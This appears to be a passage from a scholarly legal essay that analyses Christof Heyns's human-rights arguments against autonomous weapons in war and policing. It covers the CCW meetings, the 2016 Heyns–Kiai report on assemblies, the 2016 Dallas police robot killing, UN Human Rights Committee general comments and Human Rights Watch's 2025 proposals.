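This argument is hard to defend as a statement of existing law. Heyns accepted in the same article that humanitarian law determines which killings in the conduct of hostilities are arbitrary, and that it lets commanders target whole categories of people without asking whether each person poses an immediate threat. The killing in the example breaks none of the express rules, so Heyns has to find an unwritten requirement of human deliberation in the law of war. His main support is Asaro's reading and the Martens Clause, which Greece and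 the United States had already questioned. The comparison with the death penalty does not help much, because a court has to consider what the defendant did, whereas a soldier may shoot a sleeping enemy. The argument works better as a reason for states to adopt a new rule.

The result also depends on how the commander used the machine. Heyns did not want to ban every weapon that selects its own targets. He thought that if an operator sends a robot to a place with no civilians, or a programmer gives it one person's face to look for, a human being has made the important choice and the machine might not be fully autonomous. A commander who had sent the accurate machine against a known enemy position a few minutes earlier might well have had meaningful control, and Heyns would then have had no special objection to the combatant's death. His ban would cover fewer weapons than the usual definition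 of an autonomous weapon, but how many fewer depends on what counts as meaningful control, which states had not defined.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that the combatant dies whether a human or a machine decides to kill him. Heyns replied that the prospect of being killed by a machine's decision affects people while they are still alive. Following the physician Atul Gawande, he wrote that human life is a story and that the end of a story matters. He also noted that humanitarian law protects the dignity of the dead. These points show that people can reasonably care about how they die, but they don't show that being killed by an autonomous weapon is worse than being killed by shelling.

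The possibility of mercy is a better reply because it affects who dies. Some soldiers spare enemies whom the law would let them shoot. But others shoot when the law forbids it, and Heyns himself called human compliance with humanitarian law "appallingly low". Designers could also program a machine to hold back more often than the law requires, such as by firing only after an enemy has. Whether replacing soldiers with machines would save more lives than it took is a factual question, and a single story about a chivalrous pilot is too little evidence to settle it.

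Existing weapons also kill people who have no chance to plead for their lives. The U.S. delegation made a similar point in 2015, saying that any discussion of dignity must take account of the "violence to human dignity inherent in armed conflict", whatever the weapon. Heyns admitted that many targets in modern war have no real chance of appealing to the other side, but he argued that autonomous weapons would remove all hope of such an appeal, which today's weapons have not done.

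Heyns had a stronger answer available for artillery. An officer considers a particular attack shortly before the shells land, and Heyns asked for no more deliberation than that. Landmines are a harder case for him because a mine kills whoever steps on it, perhaps years after a soldier buried it, and nobody deliberates about that person. To be consistent, Heyns would have to call these deaths arbitrary too, even when the victim is an enemy soldier.

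Canada objected at the 2015 meeting by asking about "the dignity of those whose lives could be saved". Heyns repeated his 2013 example of a robot that fires only when fired upon, and wrote that such restraint might save great numbers of lives over time. He still maintained that the rights to life and dignity rule out full autonomy, even if it would save many people.

Part of the conflict disappears if soldiers can use accurate machines and keep meaningful control over them, as Heyns wanted. But waiting for a person to decide may sometimes make a weapon worse at sparing civilians. In those cases, his rule would let some civilians die so that no combatant dies by a machine's decision. It is hard to see why the combatant's dignity should count for more than the civilians' lives, especially since a civilian whom a frightened soldier shoots by mistake does not die with dignity either.

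### The chairs' reports and the formal mandate

The chair of each meeting wrote a report on his own responsibility, which did not commit the states that had attended. The 2014 report, by the French ambassador Simon-Michel, was only four pages long. According to Wareham, its legal section dealt particularly with humanitarian law, but it also recorded discussion of the right to life, human dignity, due process and protection from inhumane treatment. Biontino, who chaired the next two meetings, wrote longer reports: 27 pages in 2015 and 16 in the 2016 draft. He based the 2016 report on his daily summaries of the sessions, so it probably reflected the agenda, which had a full day for humanitarian law and part of a morning for human rights.

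At the 2016 meeting, the delegates also agreed on recommendations for the review conference that December, accepting Biontino's fourth draft. They recommended that a formal group of governmental experts consider how relevant rules of international law apply to the weapons, which could include human rights law. They listed topics including compliance with humanitarian law, ethical and moral questions, arms races and proliferation. They also said that the CCW should continue its work "while not prejudging discussions in other fora", so the Council remained free to act.

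The recommendations included Heyns's concern with human control, but in a weaker form. He and many governments spoke of "meaningful human control", while the United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment". In the recommendations, views on "appropriate human involvement" were described as important. Wareham called that phrase awkward, and Biontino presented it as a "rapprochement" between the two positions. The parties created the group in December 2016.

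The dignity argument had not produced a ban by early 2025, when the group was working on its draft text. Human Rights Watch (2025) asked the group to add a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people, arguing that such machines "strip them of their dignity". It also asked the group to delete the word "lethal", which Heyns had questioned in the same forum ten years earlier.

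## Autonomous force outside armed conflict and the 2016 Heyns–Kiai report

Heyns had a stronger case against autonomous weapons in policing than in war, because police standards already call for officers to judge each person's behaviour before using force and permit killing in far fewer circumstances. For war, he had to argue that human deliberation was an unwritten requirement.

### When police may use force

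The main standards are the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials, which a UN crime congress adopted in 1990. They are not a treaty, but human rights lawyers rely on them to decide when a police killing is arbitrary. In *Joint report of the Special Rapporteur on the rights to freedom*, Kiai and Heyns (2016) gave the Human Rights Council a summary of the resulting test. Maina Kiai, a Kenyan lawyer, was the special rapporteur on freedom of peaceful assembly and of association.

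Force needs a basis in domestic law, which should also set out how the police approve new weapons. Force must be necessary, meaning that officers use the least harmful means that will work. It must also be proportionate to the threat. Heyns gave the example of a fleeing thief. Shooting him may be the only way to stop him, but police may not kill to protect property.

Precaution applies earlier, because police have to plan an operation so that they are unlikely to need force. A state can therefore be responsible for a shooting that was unavoidable by the time the officer fired. In 1995 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the United Kingdom over three IRA members whom soldiers had shot dead in Gibraltar. The court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed they had to fire, but it faulted the planning and control of the operation.

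Principle 9 sets stricter limits on firearms. Officers may shoot only if milder means are not enough, and only to defend themselves or others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or for closely related purposes such as arresting someone who poses such a threat. They may kill intentionally only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Heyns took "imminent" to mean a matter of seconds or less.

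An armed machine might detect a man running towards it with a metal object in his hand. In a battle against a regular army, the machine mainly has to establish that he is an enemy soldier. If he is, and he is neither wounded nor surrendering, the law of war allows an attack whatever he is carrying, provided that it does not cause excessive harm to civilians nearby. Nobody has to try to arrest him first. These conditions would be hard to program, although a uniform at least gives the machine something visible to detect.

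If the same man is a protester, he belongs to no category of people whom police may shoot, so the machine would have to work out what the object is, what he means to do with it and whom he could hurt. If he has a knife but can reach only the machine, the police may not kill him. Heyns pointed out that self-defence, the usual justification when an officer shoots, is not available for a robot, because police may kill only to protect human life. If officers are standing behind the machine, lethal force might be lawful, but only if he is about to attack them, rather than running away from tear gas, and a warning, a shield or a few steps back would not be enough. The police may already have failed in their duty of precaution by sending an armed machine into a crowd with nobody there to talk to him.

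*Defending the Boundary*, a Geneva Academy briefing on autonomous weapons and human rights, draws the same contrast between the duty to "individuate" force under human rights law and the scope for "categorical killing" in war.

### Heyns's argument from 2013 to 2016

In his 2013 report, Heyns warned that governments that pursued suspected terrorists wherever they found them risked treating the world as "a single, large and perpetual battlefield". A government could also turn autonomous weapons on demonstrators and political opponents at home. Heyns repeated the remark that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups.

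He did not develop that remark, though it points to a danger that better sensors would not remove. Soldiers and police sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler who fears a refusal has a reason not to give the order. An autonomous weapon that recognised every peaceful protester could still carry out an order to shoot them. Remote-controlled weapons also weaken this restraint, but the government still has to find operators willing to fire.

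In his May 2014 talk to the CCW, which *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems* reprints, Heyns said that states should treat strikes on suspected terrorists outside any armed conflict as law enforcement. He later suggested that programming a weapon with one person's face might leave the important choice to a human. That may be enough in war, where an enemy fighter is a lawful target even when he threatens nobody at that moment. Under the human rights law that governs law enforcement, a suspect's identity does very little to justify killing him. Someone must determine that he is about to kill and that nobody can arrest him, and a programmer cannot know either in advance. A government that considers itself at war with the suspect's organisation will not accept that the strike is law enforcement, so the dispute is often about whether an armed conflict exists,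 as it is with drones.

Later in 2014, Heyns's report to the General Assembly (A/69/265) described products already on the market, including a South African riot-control drone called Skunk, an American drone that fired an 80,000-volt dart, and another that could carry a shotgun or grenade launchers. Most seem to have needed an operator to fire them. One exception was a German system that released tear gas automatically if an intruder ignored a warning and went further into a restricted area.

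In a footnote, Heyns dropped the word "lethal" from his 2013 term for the weapons because it "unduly restricts the discussion". Soldiers in battle usually use lethal force, whereas police are supposed to avoid killing. A debate confined to lethal machines would therefore miss the ones that police were most likely to buy, which can still do serious harm. In ICLA's *A drone is not a cop*, a 2014 statement from a law institute at the University of Pretoria, Heyns pointed to a growing number of people killed or badly injured by the misuse of supposedly less-lethal weapons. Police who fire a rubber bullet without need may violate the victim's right to security of the person, even if the victim recovers.

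Presenting the report in New York, Heyns said remote-controlled systems "can hardly do what police officers are supposed to do", according to UN News' *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights*. Police have to help people as well as restrain them, and a machine that can only fire cannot make an arrest. He thought the problem was worse when a computer decided on the use of force, partly because it was unclear who would be responsible for mistakes.

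In the May 2014 talk, he also suggested that force applied by a machine without human control might be "inhuman" treatment by definition. This is close to a play on words, since the ban on inhuman treatment concerns what the victim suffers. His appeal to the right to just administrative action is stronger, because that right requires an official to consider the case of the person affected. A 1995 EU directive already gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. The directive did not extend to criminal law or public security, but it would be odd to protect people from automated decisions about loans but not from automated decisions to fire rubber bullets.

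Heyns imagined snipers who have surrounded hostage-takers and must all fire at the same instant. Each sniper chooses a target, and a computer releases the shots once everyone has a clear line of fire. He considered this automated firing potentially lawful because people had made every targeting decision. His 2016 article in Human Rights Quarterly, based on the talk, concluded that weapons without meaningful human control should have no role in law enforcement. Where officers kept control, he wanted to hold them to a higher standard because better technology gave them more control over the result.

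Many states have a treaty duty to review the legality of new weapons of war. Heyns noticed that human rights law, which restricts few kinds of weapon, has no equivalent procedure, a gap that also affects ordinary police weapons. He suggested that states might need to create a review procedure for law enforcement.

### The limits of the CCW

Amnesty International (2014) raised the question of policing at the first CCW expert meeting, on 13 May 2014. It told delegates to explore whether the CCW could deal with law enforcement at all. It supported a ban that included less-lethal robots, and it asked states not ready for a ban to adopt Heyns's moratorium and extend it to those weapons. In a written statement to the Human Rights Council that June, it gave the example of robots firing multiple rubber bullets or electric-shock darts, and warned that such weapons could help governments suppress protest.

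Article 1 of the convention settles most of Amnesty's question. The convention originally covered wars between states and certain struggles against colonial or foreign rule. A 2001 amendment extended it to civil wars for states that accept the amendment, but excluded "internal disturbances and tensions, such as riots, isolated and sporadic acts of violence". The convention and its existing protocols therefore do not cover a police robot at a demonstration.

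The parties could set a different scope for autonomous weapons, because paragraph 7 of the amended article allows later protocols to do so. But they would need consensus, and the instrument they agreed to elaborate in November 2026 concerns humanitarian law. A protocol that banned transfers, as the one on blinding lasers does, might reduce the supply to police forces, but a state could still build its own weapons.

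Heyns told the CCW in April 2015 that it was the right forum for lethal military autonomous weapons. He warned that part of the problem would "fall through the cracks" unless the Council and similar bodies dealt with autonomous weapons in law enforcement. In his last report to the General Assembly, in September 2016, he called this a "clear protection gap". The gap was his best reason for keeping the Council involved, because inviting human rights lawyers to the CCW would not close it.

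### The report on assemblies

Heyns first recommended a ban to the Council in a report that the Council had requested on another subject. In March 2014 it had asked for practical recommendations on managing assemblies, such as demonstrations, strikes and sit-ins. Kiai and Heyns held four consultations with states and four with civil society and other experts, and received 37 replies to a questionnaire. Their 23-page report covers matters such as advance notice of protests, arrests, filming and the use of privately owned spaces.

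Very little of the 2016 Heyns–Kiai report concerns autonomous weapons. In a paragraph on remote-controlled weapons, Kiai and Heyns wrote that officers using advanced technology must always "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force". They recommended that autonomous weapons "that require no meaningful human control should be prohibited", and that police should use remote-controlled force only with the greatest caution. They also repeated Heyns's 2014 request that the High Commissioner for Human Rights convene experts on less-lethal weapons and unmanned systems.

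The two rules are not fully consistent. In Heyns's hostage example, the computer carries out the "actual release" of force, but Heyns thought the snipers had meaningful control because each had chosen a target. Read strictly, the rule on personal control would forbid this rescue, which he had defended twice at the CCW. Kiai and Heyns may have wanted a stricter rule for crowds, where a bad shot is more likely to hit a bystander, but they did not say so.

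*Joint Statement* (Heyns and Kiai, 2016), delivered when they presented the report on 9 March 2016, mentions the ban in half a sentence. In April 2015, Heyns had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons at the CCW for the first time and explained why he had changed his mind. The moratorium of 2013 was meant to give people, including himself, time to decide. Since then, he had come to use the idea of meaningful human control to separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. His new position was stricter than the moratorium but covered fewer weapons.

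Stop Killer Robots' *UN rapporteurs call for ban* invited all states to respond to the recommendation. Governments' replies are hard to trace, as might be expected for a recommendation that took up only a few lines of a report about protests. Taking part in the consultations did not commit any state to the result. Chile endorsed a ban at the CCW a month later, but it was responding to the talk Heyns gave there. In September Heyns was still urging the Council to remain seized of autonomous weapons in policing, so it had probably not acted on the recommendation.

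### Calm machines and the Dallas robot

Heyns had accepted in 2013 that robots do not panic and can wait until someone shoots at them before firing back. This argument seems even stronger for police robots than for military ones. An officer who mistakes a phone for a gun may shoot out of fear, while a machine could hold its fire and risk being hit.

But waiting is safe only while the machine is the sole target. If the man is running at a bystander, the bystander may die if the machine waits, so it has to judge the man's intentions. Remote control offers most of the same benefit, since an operator in a van has nothing to fear from the man either. Autonomy adds speed. This might matter when a hostage-taker comes into view for a split second, a case Heyns mentioned, but police more often need time to calm things down.

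Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) adds that people may not know how to behave in front of a robot, so it might mistake their fear for aggression. Designers could test for this practical danger. The report argues less convincingly that a machine could not predict emotions because it has none. Software can learn to predict what people do without sharing their feelings. A ban based on the claim that machines will never read behaviour as well as a police officer could lose its justification as the technology improves.

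The other objection was that no police force had such weapons. Heyns agreed in 2014 that autonomous weapons were not yet in use, but he noted that under its founding resolution the Council must help prevent violations as well as respond to them. Spagnolo (2017) subtitled *Human rights implications of autonomous weapon systems in domestic law enforcement* "sci-fi reflections ...". The German tear-gas system did use force without a human decision, but it was a fixed device guarding a restricted area, so under the distinction Heyns drew in 2013 it was probably automatic and not autonomous. There was therefore little evidence of an immediate need. The better argument for acting early was that the police would lose little from a ban if it came before they had bought the machines and before manufacturers had an interest in defending them.

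On 7 July 2016, four months after Kiai and Heyns presented their report, a gunman in Dallas shot dead five police officers. After negotiations failed, the police attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him by remote control and set off the charge, killing him.

Officers chose the target, steered the robot and triggered the explosion, so it was not an autonomous weapon, and they appear to have met Kiai and Heyns's requirement of personal control. Under the ordinary test for police force, which still applied, the killing was lawful only if the gunman remained an imminent threat to someone's life and the police could not safely wait or capture him. He had killed and was still armed, but he was cornered, and the robot's operators were out of his reach. The police chief said that other options would have put officers in grave danger. The Dallas killing supports Heyns's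 warning that police would find lethal uses for unmanned machines, but it does not show whether they would let a machine choose whom to kill.

### General Comment 36 and the 2025 Human Rights Watch report

The Human Rights Committee, which is separate from the Council, then took up the issue. It is a body of independent experts that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and its general comments are authoritative but non-binding interpretations of the treaty. In General Comment 36, adopted in 2018, the Committee said that states should not develop or operate autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment", in war or in peace, unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life. This conditional restriction is closer to Heyns's position in 2013, when he put the burden of proof on those who wanted to deploy the weapons, than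 to his 2016 call for prohibition.

The Committee went further in 2020 in General Comment 37, on peaceful assembly, stating that fully autonomous weapons capable of lethal force against participants "must never be used for law enforcement during an assembly". Heyns had joined the Committee by then and led the drafting of this comment, so it is not independent support for his view, though he had to persuade his colleagues. The sentence leaves out machines that can fire only tear gas or rubber bullets, which he had tried in 2014 to bring into the discussion.

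Human Rights Watch cited both comments in 2025, along with Kiai and Heyns's two rules. In 2014 it had written about the rights to life, dignity and a remedy, and in 2025 it added peaceful assembly, non-discrimination and privacy. It argued that developers would need mass surveillance to train weapons that use AI, that biased software could misidentify people from racial minorities or people with disabilities as threats, and that the existence of such weapons could be enough to frighten people away from protests. The concerns about surveillance and fear also apply to police drones under full human control, so a ban on autonomous weapons would only partly address them.

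Human Rights Watch called for a treaty that would cover peacetime policing as well as war and would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or inherently lack meaningful human control. It wanted states to negotiate the treaty in a forum that, unlike the CCW, decides by vote.
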